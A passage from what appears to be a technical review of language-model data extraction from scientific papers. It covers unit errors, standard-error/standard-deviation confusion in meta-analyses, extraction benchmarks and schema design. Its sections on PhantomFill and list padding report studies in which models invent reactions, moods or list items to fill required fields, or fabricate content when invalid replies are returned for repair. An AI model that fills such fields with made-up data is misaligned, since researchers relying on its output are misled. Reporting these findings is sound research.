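| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Q4 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Q8 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 98.0% | 69.9% |

Mistral Small 4 gave 301 wrong answers to the restated problems. Of these, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000.

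In one problem, the model had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres. Writing 0.319 Å for 0.319 nm is the same error, because the unit changes but the number is not converted.

Mistral's accuracy depended heavily on the type of problem. It was right 98% of the time when adding two volumes, 61% when finding a fraction of a container's capacity, and 44% when multiplying a length by a number of objects. The last two types accounted for 253 of the 265 errors, so the overall score of 69.9% partly reflects how many problems of each type the test contained.

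Mistral's answers to the restated problems were also very short, with a median of 11 tokens, compared with medians of 53 to 205 for the other models. It may have failed to convert partly because it wrote out so little working, although Atta-Duncan didn't test this. If so, the same problem could affect data extraction, where the required format often has room for a value but not for the steps that lead to it.

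Atta-Duncan ran five open models in compressed form on artificial problems, so the rates don't carry over to scientific papers. The experiment does show that general skill at arithmetic doesn't guarantee correct units, since Mistral was nearly as accurate as the others before the unit changed.

Another part of the experiment shows how software can cause an error of scale after the model has answered correctly. When quantities were in scientific notation, GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% at first, because the scoring program didn't accept answers such as "1.494 × 10⁴". After Atta-Duncan rewrote the answers in a form the program could read, the score was 98.8%. Rejecting such an answer at least avoids storing a wrong value, whereas a program that read only "1.494" would have stored a value 10,000 times too small.

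### Unit changes in the middle of a calculation

Models also have trouble when the unit changes partway through their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, the solution switched units. For example, a runner's total of 240 minutes became 14,400 seconds, although the question asked for hours.

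The switch lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2% on 100 problems. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, fell from 83% to 50%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 97% to 77%. Only those two drops were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 100% to 98%.

Aravindan and Kejriwal found that when a solution contained a changed unit, models frequently carried it through to the final answer without comment. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered 9,600 seconds to a question that asked for minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 10,800 seconds where the original solution had 180 minutes, detected the change and switched back to minutes. When a solution contained a false sum instead, models often recalculated it or pointed out the mistake.

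The inserted steps were correct, since 240 minutes is 14,400 seconds. Many of the questions also didn't specify a unit. If a question asks only how long something takes, an answer in seconds may be correct even though the scoring expected minutes, so the drop in accuracy probably overstates the number of real errors. In a database, the same answer would be an error because each field has a fixed unit. If 9,600 seconds is entered as 9,600 in a "minutes" field, the record is wrong by a factor of 60, even if the reasoning was sound.

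### When a test leaves out the units

When six language models copied results from the same papers, Ritzert initially found problems in converting the numbers to a common unit for QM9, a dataset of small molecules and their calculated properties. Machine-learning papers that use QM9 report how far their predictions are from the calculated values, and may give energy errors in electronvolts or thousandths of an electronvolt. Ritzert doesn't say which properties or units were involved.

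The rate of disagreement in that comparison was very low, but the comparison excluded QM9, the one dataset known to have caused unit problems. Many results on the leaderboard are accuracies, which mainly need converting from percentages to fractions. All six models did this correctly for the Penn94 table, returning values such as 0.7433.

A test can check units without penalising equivalent ways of writing the same quantity. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), which describes a database of solar cells, converts the extracted and correct values to standard units before comparing them. Ordinary code does this with a fixed list of conversions. "2 days" then matches "48 hours", but 0.319 nm does not match 0.319 Å.

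### Why a whole paper's values shift together

A single unit error can affect many values, whereas a misread point on a plot usually affects one. A unit often appears only once, in a column heading, caption or axis label, and applies to every number below or beside it. If the model misses the "nm" above a column of 20 lattice constants and labels them as ångströms, all 20 records would be ten times too small.

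The nine errors from the potassium niobate paper follow this pattern, with one factor for the piezoelectric coefficients and another for the stiffness constants. The pattern is less clear in the alloy study. Its 310 very small values came from 166 papers, about two per paper, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether the model converted other values from the same papers correctly.

An error that multiplies every value copied from a paper by the same factor is hard to find by comparing those values with each other. Alloy B's lattice constant is 1.6% larger than alloy A's whether or not the records use the right unit. A graph of the wrong values has the same shape as a graph of the right ones, with different numbers on the axis. On a logarithmic scale, every point moves up or down by the same distance.

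Unit, scale and conversion errors don't average out. If a model misreads 20 points on a plot by random amounts, some readings will be too high and others too low, so the average may be close to the truth. If it records all 20 values ten times too small, the average is also ten times too small, and adding more values from that paper doesn't correct it.

Comparing values across papers can expose a unit error if most of the other values are right. Manoj and colleagues point out that this fails when the same mistake affects most papers. If most papers in a field report a quantity in nanometres and the model never converts it to ångströms, the correct values from the few papers that use ångströms will look like outliers.

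A single missed unit that shifts every value in a table is easier to correct than misread points, which need correcting one at a time. A person who finds one of the unit errors has probably found them all, and can correct the table by multiplying every value by the same factor.

### Why large errors are easier to find

A lattice constant of 0.319 Å is easy to recognize as wrong because most true values lie within a range of 0.1 dex, so an error of 1 dex moves a value far outside that range.

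The same error can go unnoticed in a quantity that varies more. *Finding the dark matter* describes EnzyExtract, which uses a language model to collect data on enzymes. The data include the Michaelis constant, the concentration of starting material at which an enzyme works at half its maximum speed. Papers give it in units such as millimolar and micromolar, which differ by a factor of 1,000. True values can differ by more than that between enzymes, so an entry 1,000 times too large may look like an ordinary value for a different enzyme.

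*Finding the dark matter* compares 23,308 extracted Michaelis constants with values in BRENDA, an established enzyme database. The average absolute difference was 0.19 and the root-mean-square difference 0.70, presumably in dex. The root-mean-square difference gives large errors more weight because it squares the differences before averaging them. The two measures would be equal if every value were off by the same amount.

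The gap between the average and root-mean-square differences suggests that most values agreed closely and a few were very far off. If 95% of the values matched exactly and 5% were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the average difference would be 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and the root-mean-square difference would be √(0.05 × 3²) = 0.67. These numbers are close to the reported ones, but they don't prove that units were the cause, because different experimental conditions or errors in BRENDA could produce a similar pattern. The paper suggests ambiguous units and conditions as a possible reason that Michaelis constants agreed less well than the enzymes' maximum rates, the other quantity it compared.

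Manoj and colleagues measured how the size of an error affects detection. They took the published properties of two crystals, which have to satisfy certain physical equations, and changed one value at a time. They counted a mismatch between the two sides of an equation as an error if it was more than three times the measurement uncertainty. Changing a value by a factor of ten produced mismatches of 15 to 18 times the uncertainty. Increasing a value by 10% produced a mismatch of only 0.9 times the uncertainty, so the check missed it.

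A simple limit on plausible values can miss even large unit errors. In artificial data that Manoj and colleagues designed to resemble a literature database, such limits caught only 38% of unit errors, because the other incorrect values still fell within the allowed range.

Small unit errors are even harder to detect. Until the late 1940s, many crystallographers measured lengths in kX units, which are about 0.2% longer than ångströms, and some older papers labelled the values as ångströms. A lattice constant of 3.19 kX is 3.196 Å. If a model records it as 3.19 Å, the error is smaller than the difference in lattice constant between many neighbouring alloys, and checking the value against a plausible range would not catch it.

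## Accuracy in systematic reviews and the effect of errors on pooled results

A systematic review gathers the studies that address a question, often so that a meta-analysis can pool their results. For an event such as death, the meta-analyst needs the number of people in each group and how many of them had the event. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the meta-analyst needs each group's size, mean and standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual results spread around the mean. *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews* extracted these same numbers when trying to reproduce a published review.

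A trial that compares the blood pressure of two groups contributes six numbers, which all have to describe the same outcome at the same time. If a model takes the treated group's mean from week 12 and the control group's from week 52, both numbers are in the paper, but the difference between them isn't the effect of the treatment at either time. If a model gets each number right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 74% (0.95⁶) of its six-number records will be entirely right.

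### A standard error recorded as a standard deviation

Papers often give a result as "52 ± 2" and explain the "±" only in a footnote. The 2 may be the SD or the standard error (SE), which describes the uncertainty in the mean. The SE equals SD/√n, where n is the number of people in the group. If n is 25 and the SE is 2, the SD is 2 × √25 = 10. A model that records 2 as the SD has copied the digit correctly but understated the spread by a factor of five.

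Meta-analysts usually weight each study by 1 divided by the variance of its result, so that more precise studies count for more. The variance of a mean is SD²/n. For a group of 25 with an SD of 10, the variance is 100/25 = 4, but entering the standard error of 2 as the SD makes it 4/25 = 0.16. The weight rises from 0.25 to 6.25, which is 25 times too large. If the same mistake is made for both groups in a comparison of two groups of 25, the variances of the difference are 8 and 0.32, and the weight is again 25 times too large.

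Suppose ten trials of this size each have a true SD of 10. The difference between the groups is 1 point in nine trials and 3 points in the tenth. With the correct SDs, the pooled difference is 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to 2.95, so the trials don't show a clear effect. If the model records the SE as the SD in the tenth trial, that trial gets 74% of the weight. The pooled difference becomes 2.47, with an interval from 1.52 to 3.42, and the effect looks well established.

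A random-effects model can reduce the effect of such errors because it allows for real differences between studies, which makes their weights more equal. It wouldn't help here because the ten results are so close together, relative to their uncertainty, that the usual estimate of those differences is zero.

The mistake affects results differently when studies measure an outcome on different scales. Meta-analysts then divide each difference by the SD to get a standardized mean difference. A difference of 3 points should give 3/10 = 0.3, but the mistake gives 3/2 = 1.5. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) follows guidelines under which 0.2 is a small effect and 1.2 a very large one. The trial's weight falls by about a fifth instead of rising, because the variance of a standardized difference depends mainly on the group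 sizes and grows slightly with the effect. The pooled result for the ten trials still rises from 0.12 to 0.21.

The effect of a unit error depends on whether the meta-analysis uses standardized differences. If every value from a trial is ten times too small, the standardized difference is still correct, because the difference and the SD shrink by the same factor. In a meta-analysis of unstandardized differences, the trial's result is ten times too small and its weight is 100 times too large.

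People also confuse standard errors (SEs) with standard deviations (SDs). *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a check of 42 reviews from one group within Cochrane, a network that produces medical reviews. Half the reviews contained errors, and about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as taking an SE for an SD. All the data-handling errors changed the pooled results, but none changed a review's conclusions.

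Some papers report no SD, only a median and a range or quartiles. Formulas exist for estimating the SD from these, but *The dangers of using three-number summaries to estimate unknown standard deviations* (2026) warns that the estimates can be far off and can greatly exaggerate effects. If a model applies such a formula without saying so, the meta-analyst cannot know that the SD was inferred and that the result needs a sensitivity analysis, a rerun with other plausible SDs.

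### Study details and results

Models extract descriptions of a study more reliably than its results. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini on 58 randomized trials from six published meta-analyses about high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. Recall ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 for study information such as authors and participants' characteristics, and from 0.70 to 0.78 for details used to judge a trial's quality. For statistical results, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.76, depending on the model and the instructions.

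Naming the outcomes needed for each meta-analysis raised recall by about 15 percentage points on average and lowered precision by less than one. Asking a model to review its own answer raised recall by only about two points.

Across all the tests, 88% of the errors were missing values, 10% were wrong values and 0.7% were wrong units. In one case, a model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. Gemini scored each extracted value by comparing it with the correct one, and its labels matched human judgments in 96% of 900 sampled fields. But Gemini didn't receive the papers while scoring, so the scoring couldn't distinguish invented values from misattributed ones.

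From these results, Li and colleagues propose three levels of automation:

1. **Study information:** the model extracts it, and a person glances at flagged items.
2. **Quality assessments:** the model drafts answers and points to supporting passages, and a person reviews them.
3. **Statistical results:** the model extracts them, and a person confirms each one against the paper.

The third level may save less work than it seems to. With the best instructions, recall for statistical results was about 76%, so a person who checked only the values the model returned would miss the rest. To find them, that person would have to search the paper again.

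The study of sepsis papers by Oami and colleagues, which found far more omissions than fabrications, also shows a gap between study details and results. The table gives the share of items without an error, averaged over three sessions with the basic instructions:

| Model | Study details | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |

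Telling the models to think step by step made little difference to the study details. Telling Gemini to find and fix problems in its first answer raised its score for outcomes to 63.0%, though the result varied a lot between sessions.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between study details and outcomes, because reviewers counted a study detail as free of error if about 80% of the information was there, but counted an outcome as free of error only if its numbers were right.

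*Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 43 psychology papers about networks of symptoms and moods. Claude 4.6 Opus got 91.3% of the fields right, Claude 4.5 Haiku 90.6%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 88.9%, GPT-5.2 88.7% and GPT-5 mini 79.6%. The researchers had asked models to answer "check" when unsure, and GPT-5 mini scored lower largely because it did so in 11% of cases.

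The models extracted numbers well, getting the sample size right 98.1% of the time and the number of measurements per day right 97.2% of the time. They were right only 72.6% of the time for the country and for the software used to estimate the networks. A paper usually states its sample size directly but may describe the software over several sentences, and the graders marked a list wrong if it had one item too many or too few. The test included no means, SDs or effect sizes, so a score of 91% is little evidence that these models could supply the data for a meta-analysis.

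Results can also be easy to extract if the paper states them plainly. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, people checked 1,075 fields that a model had extracted from 25 published meta-analyses. The model was right for 94.6% of effect estimates and 91.3% of confidence intervals. A meta-analysis usually gives its pooled effect in a sentence or at the bottom of a chart, while a trial may spread the six numbers over several tables.

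Accuracy can fall much further when a field requires judgment. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 91 papers. The models scored 89% to 93% on simple categories but 3% to 16% on fields that required clinical judgment or information from several parts of a paper. Strict matching caused part of that drop. All four models scored zero on one field because their answers were in a different form from the reference answers.

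### When the pieces don't stay together

In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested how accuracy changes as a record gets more complicated. They ran GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, on 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, agriculture and civil engineering. The papers reported associations between an independent variable, such as drought, and a dependent variable, such as plant growth.

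Each task asked for more pieces of information that belonged together. The table shows F1 averaged over both models and two ways of supplying the papers, one at a time or all the papers from a field at once:

| What the model had to return | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Pairs of independent and dependent variables | 0.26 |
| Pairs with the statistical method | 0.21 |
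| Pairs with the method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

The models often found the right information but combined it wrongly. In tasks involving pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong answers had the two variables reversed. In tasks that also asked for the method, with or without the conditions and effect size, 21.6% of the wrong answers had a correct pair attached to details from a different analysis. This second error resembles the confusion of table rows described earlier, except that the details may come from different tables or from the text. Supplying all the papers at once lowered the overall score from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2.

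The zero in the last row is doubtful. For the same task, Tan and D'Souza also report an average recall of 0.45 in papers with one to five associations and 0.32 in papers with more than 30. With recall that high, F1 could round to zero only if more than 99% of the returned records were wrong. The recall figures probably come from a looser way of matching records, but Tan and D'Souza don't explain the difference.

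Tan and D'Souza report that the input for all the papers in a field was about 20,000 tokens long, or roughly 2,000 per paper. A full article is usually several times longer. If the figure is right, the conversion from PDF lost much of the text, and the models may never have received many of the results they were supposed to extract. One person prepared all the reference answers, so some of the mismatches may be debatable. The steady decline in scores from single facts to pairs is more convincing than their exact values.

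Tan and D'Souza also asked the models for totals and averages. The models extracted sample sizes with an F1 of 0.66, but correctly counted the papers with more than 100 participants or samples in only 20% of cases. They got the average sample size wrong more than 60% of the time. Much of this is due to the scoring, which required exact answers, so missing a single paper was enough to make an answer wrong.

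The effect of leaving out a paper depends on which paper it is. The nine medical papers had sample sizes from 184 to 1,323,052, with an average of 154,642. Leaving out the largest would reduce the average to 8,591, while leaving out the smallest would raise it by about an eighth. Similarly, when one large study has most of the weight in a pooled estimate, leaving it out can change the result more than leaving out a small one.

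The August 2026 conference version of the paper still covers two models, so it adds nothing about newer ones such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence is from newer open models on a similar task in agriculture.

### Repeating a meta-analysis with extracted data

Most tests only count errors. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, also repeated a published analysis with the data the models extracted. The original analysis examined whether intercropping, or growing two crops together, uses land more efficiently when the crops' growing seasons overlap less.

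The measure of efficiency is the land-equivalent ratio. To calculate it, the researcher divides each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone, then adds the two results. If barley yields 60% as much in the mixture as alone and peas yield 50% as much, the ratio is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so growing the crops separately would take 10% more land. The ratio is still correct if all four yields have the same unit error, but not if one yield comes from the wrong fertilizer treatment.

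Six open models, including versions of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, extracted 42 fields from the text of 90 papers. The highest average score was 0.577, on a scale similar to F1. A single prompt generally worked better than a two-stage process or a team of AI agents. The team of agents produced 15 records for one paper that had two.

The human data for the 90 papers gave a slope of 0.290 (95% confidence interval 0.166 to 0.413), which means the ratio rises by about 0.29 between crops whose seasons overlap completely and crops whose seasons don't overlap at all. With a single prompt, all six models' data gave positive slopes, five of them significantly above zero. Most were steeper than the slope from the human data. Qwen3.6-27B's data gave the closest slope, 0.295, but its confidence interval included zero, so a researcher using that data would have found no clear effect.

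The models got the direction of the trend right from data that were only moderately accurate. This is limited reassurance, because a fairly strong trend can survive a lot of random error. The researchers also matched the extracted records to the human ones before fitting the slope, which presumably removed some surplus records. This step wouldn't be possible in a new review, where there are no human records to match.

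Missing papers may matter as much as wrong values. The published slope for all 100 papers in the original study was about 0.211, compared with 0.290 for the 90 papers in the test. People extracted the data for both, so the difference probably reflects the ten missing papers. This analysis also shows a weakness in sorting fields into safe and risky ones. Sowing and harvest dates, which look like background details, determine how much the seasons overlap here, so an error in a date changes the slope.

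*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Its system of AI agents searches for studies, extracts the statistics and runs the meta-analysis, and its pooled effects were similar to those from experts. But that application involved only about 28 studies and 20 extracted results, and errors in opposite directions can leave a pooled effect almost unchanged.

### How often people make mistakes

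Papers about automated extraction often point out that people aren't very accurate either. Simsa and colleagues, for example, cite a finding that about two-thirds of meta-analyses contain extraction errors, which change the statistical significance of the result in 7% of cases. The figures come from Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 201 reviews of the harms of medical treatments against the original trials.

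The data for 1,762 of 10,386 trials (17.0%) could not be reproduced. These trials affected 554 of 829 meta-analyses (66.8%) and 171 of 201 reviews (85.1%). The percentage rises at each level because a meta-analysis counts as affected if it includes even one of these trials, and a review counts as affected if it includes even one affected meta-analysis.

About half of the 1,762 cases were wrong numbers. One meta-analysis recorded 482 people with heart failure in a trial that reported 68, and the 482 were people who had stopped treatment because of side effects. In 2% of cases, the reviewers had put the right numbers in the wrong groups. Some of the other cases weren't copying errors. In 30% of all cases, the outcome was so poorly defined that nobody could work out where the reviewers' numbers came from, and in 13%, the reviewers had assumed there were no events because the trial didn't mention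 any.

The 7% is a share of the 288 meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated, all of which had errors and had correct numbers available. Correcting the errors changed the statistical significance of 19 (6.6%), the direction of the effect in 10 (3.5%), and the size of the effect by at least 20% in 37 (12.8%). *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* repeated the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews and found some differences, but none that it classed as meaningful.

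These percentages aren't comparable with the models' scores, because Xu and colleagues counted trials and most tests of models count single fields. Wrong numbers and swapped groups affected 900 of the 10,386 trials, or 8.7%. Each trial contributed four numbers (two group sizes and two event counts), so an error rate of about 2% per number would produce that percentage if errors were independent. The human meta-analysis that Gulikers checked had a similar rate.

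By that standard, the newer models match people's accuracy on sample sizes, where Simsa and colleagues found 1.9% of answers wrong, but they haven't been shown to match it on trial results. In the test by Li and colleagues, 8% to 19% of the statistical values the models returned were wrong with the best instructions, though those models are now old.

### Is it enough to match people?

Researchers have an obvious reason to use a model if it makes no more mistakes than a person and costs far less. Claude 4.6 Opus processed the 43 psychology papers for $10.70. The human data used to judge the models also contain mistakes. When Simsa and colleagues rechecked 65 answers that most of the models had apparently got wrong, they corrected the human data for 31% of them. They didn't recheck answers on which the models and the human data agreed, so any errors common to both remain.

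A model that makes errors at the same rate as human reviewers may not be as safe to rely on, because different people tend to make different mistakes. If one of several teams reviewing the same trials records 482 cases of heart failure instead of 68, its results will differ from the others' and someone may look into it. But teams that all use the same model may all record 482, and their agreement will make the number look correct.

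Different models can also make the same mistakes. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, compared two models on 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on 21, not counting partly correct answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 / 384). Both were wrong on 15, so agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that a value is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

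That doesn't show that models share more errors than people do. Some fields are hard for everyone, and a mistake in the reference answers would make both models look wrong. People's errors may be correlated too. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 83% of reviews reported using two extractors. Reviews that reported a second extractor or checker had about the same odds of containing errors as the others (odds ratio 0.9, with a wide interval from 0.3 to 2.5).

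*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares models and experts more directly, using papers about microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations of a study, while the experts named different ones. On long answers in general, though, the models overlapped about as much as the experts did. Neither result concerns copied numbers, so the claim that models' errors are more correlated is plausible but largely untested.

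It's also unclear whether models' or people's mistakes are harder to find. A model's wrong values usually look reasonable, but so did the 482 wrong values in the reviews. Only seven of the 201 reviews documented the details of their extraction, so later readers have little to check. But a model can return a supporting quotation with every value, as the psychology pipeline required. This only helps if someone reads the quotations, and people may read fewer of them as the models' average accuracy improves.

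Matching the average accuracy of human extractors is not enough to justify replacing them with a model. A model that gets every title and sample size right can reach 90% overall while confusing standard errors with standard deviations, and that confusion can determine the pooled result. A fairer test would have people and models extract the same six numbers from the same trials, then compare the pooled estimates and count the mistakes that members of each group had in common.

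## Schema validation, dimension checks and plausible ranges

Ordinary code can check thousands of extracted records in seconds, testing whether each has the right form, a unit that suits the quantity, and a plausible value. How much these checks catch depends on what the records contain, so a researcher has to plan the checks before extraction begins.

### What a schema can require

A schema can give each field a type, such as string, number or list, or restrict it to a fixed set of options called an enum. OpenAI also accepts patterns that a string must match, limits on a number, and a minimum or maximum length for a list. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* lists minimum and maximum among the supported keywords. Claude's structured outputs don't support numerical limits, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, so code has to check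 those limits afterwards.

As with OpenAI, every field is mandatory in the schemas that Anthropic's software builds from Java classes. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that the software ignores any setting that marks a field as optional.

A schema for the lattice constants in the running example might have these fields:

```
"alloy":      {"type": "string"}
"phase":      {"enum": ["BCC", "FCC", "other"]}
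"condition":  {"type": "string"}
"property":   {"enum": ["lattice constant"]}
"value":      {"type": "number"}
"unit":       {"enum": ["Å"]}
```

The record that gives alloy A a lattice constant of 0.319 Å passes all these checks because it has all six fields, 0.319 is a number, and Å is the permitted unit. The schema doesn't check the size of the number or whether the unit matches the one in the paper.

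### How a schema can cause a unit error

This schema can even produce the error. When software enforces a schema by blocking tokens, a technique called constrained decoding, it shares out the blocked tokens' probability among the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token *s* as

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z

where P(s) is the model's original probability for the token and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

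Suppose the model has copied 0.319 into the "value" field and is about to write the unit. The table is in nanometres, so the model gives "nm" a probability of 95% and "Å" 4%. The schema allows only "Å", so Z, the total probability of the allowed units, is 0.04, and the probability of "Å" becomes 0.04/0.04, or 100%. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written 0.319 nm, which breaks the schema but is correct and easy to convert.

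A schema that allows only numbers can make a model invent a missing value. Even if the model gives "null" a probability of 95%, it has to write a number.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a constraint cannot make the correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. Neither example contradicts the proof, because in both the schema rules out a correct answer. Even when the proof applies, the constraint does little to prevent plausible errors. If 3.19 and 3.21 are both allowed at some step, dividing by Z raises their probabilities by the same factor.

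### Does a required format lower accuracy?

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer maths, science and logic questions in JSON and three other formats. For six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format during decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. Letting the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer recovered most of the loss.

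*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with most of the loss coming from enforcement. Enforcement lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B by 25.3, although the figure for gpt-oss-20b was noisy. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, constraints on the format and the permitted answers raised the accuracy of six models by 2.8 to 5.8 points when the reasoning stayed the same.

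The effect evidently depends on the model, so a researcher should run a sample of papers with and without enforcement. These tasks also involve more reasoning than copying a number from a table.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction from 35 PDFs with six models from 2025. Switching from describing the schema in the prompt to using the providers' structured output modes lowered the share of valid replies from 51% to 37%. Much of the drop came from schemas that the providers rejected. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had 31 fields.

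GPT-5's score on loan agreements also fell, from 86.9% to 70.0% of fields. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that enforcing the format may have left the model less capacity for reading the document. But two invalid replies could also explain the drop. An invalid reply scored zero on every field, and the drop was 22 of 130 fields, about what two of the ten agreements would contribute.

A reply can fit the schema and still contain many errors. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) found in *The Structured Output Benchmark* that 99.3% of GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the reference. Exact matching exaggerates the gap because it counts "United States" as wrong when the reference is "American".

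### Required fields and invented answers

Accuracy tests usually ask for information that is in the document. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when it isn't. One task showed models a social media post with its numbers of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked how people were reacting. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON without that option |
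|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form. Opus also refused in 39 of 53 attempts. The effect of the schema is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost always reported the lack of evidence when the format allowed it.

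The option didn't help the open models much. Usman also ran five of them with enforced decoding, which allowed them to choose the option. In about 200 replies, none of them used it for the overall mood, the main themes or a typical reaction.

Whether the model invented a value also depended on the type of field. Given a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 attempts but never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quotation was available, while the mood field accepted only a few fixed options. A field that accepts only numbers also leaves no room for an explanation, so it probably carries a similar risk. Usman didn't test numerical fields or scientific papers, so the percentages can't be applied to them.

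Some instructions make the problem worse. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured data from images, tells models that can't find the value for a required field with fixed options to use the first option if the schema has no default. This keeps the reply valid, but in a database whose list of units began with Å, a missing unit would be recorded as ångströms, and nobody could tell it had been missing.

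Requiring a minimum list length can also produce false entries. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open models 558 documents, such as emails and receipts, and asked them to list all items of a certain kind. When a document had fewer items than the schema's minimum, 55.4% of the lists were too long, compared with 34.5% when the schema had no minimum. Enforcing the minimum during decoding raised the share to 90.1%, and allowing "N/A" lowered it to 51.0%.

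Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, such as an email sign-off. Requiring a minimum number of alloys per paper could similarly lead a model to include alloys that the paper mentions only for comparison. However, Barali and Paudel tested lists of single strings, not records with several fields.

Software often responds to an invalid reply by sending it back to the model with the error message. The pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* does this up to three times. This is a sensible way to repair a missing bracket, but a model can also resolve the error by making something up. When Barali and Paudel sent back lists that were shorter than the minimum, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

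### A better record

The simple schema asks the model to find a number, convert it and label it, but keeps only the result. A better one keeps what the paper printed and leaves the conversion to code:

```
{
  "alloy": "A",
  "phase": "BCC",
  "condition": "as-cast",
  "quantity_kind": "lattice constant",
  "location": "Table 2, row A, column 1",
  "as_printed": "0.319",
  "number": 0.319,
  "printed_unit": "nm",
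  "missing_reason": null
}
```

**`quantity_kind`** names the quantity and determines which units and values are acceptable. It should be more specific than a label like "length", which would cover both a lattice constant and a Burgers vector. "Standard deviation" and "standard error" should be separate options, with a third option, "unclear", for a "±" that the paper never explains.

**`location`** identifies the table cell, sentence or plot a value came from, so a person can check the record without searching the whole paper. It also makes suspicious values from the same column easy to group.

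**`as_printed`** holds the exact characters, including any symbols that a number field would lose. *From unstructured to structured* warns that models tend to turn "~400 °C" into "400 °C". Similarly, "<0.05" could become 0.05, and "52 ± 2" could lose its second number. For a value read from a plot, this field should be null, since the paper didn't print the number.

This field also makes some inferred values easier to find. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) describes a paper that gave an alloy's base strength as 165 MPa and the contribution from small particles as 244.3 MPa. The model added them and returned 409 MPa as an experimental value. The source paper has no "409" to copy, so the model would have to leave the field empty or invent a string. But 62.5% of the 40 errors in that test were confusions, mostly properties assigned to the wrong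 material, and the printed string could be correct in those cases.

**`number`** is the printed number in a form that code can use, before any conversion. Code can compare it with `as_printed` and flag the record if the digits differ.

`printed_unit` should hold the unit as it appears in the paper, including any power of ten. If the heading is ambiguous, as in "k × 10³ (s⁻¹)", the field should hold the whole heading so that a person can decide what it means. A free text field works better than a short list of units, because a list that omits the paper's unit would force the model to choose a wrong one.

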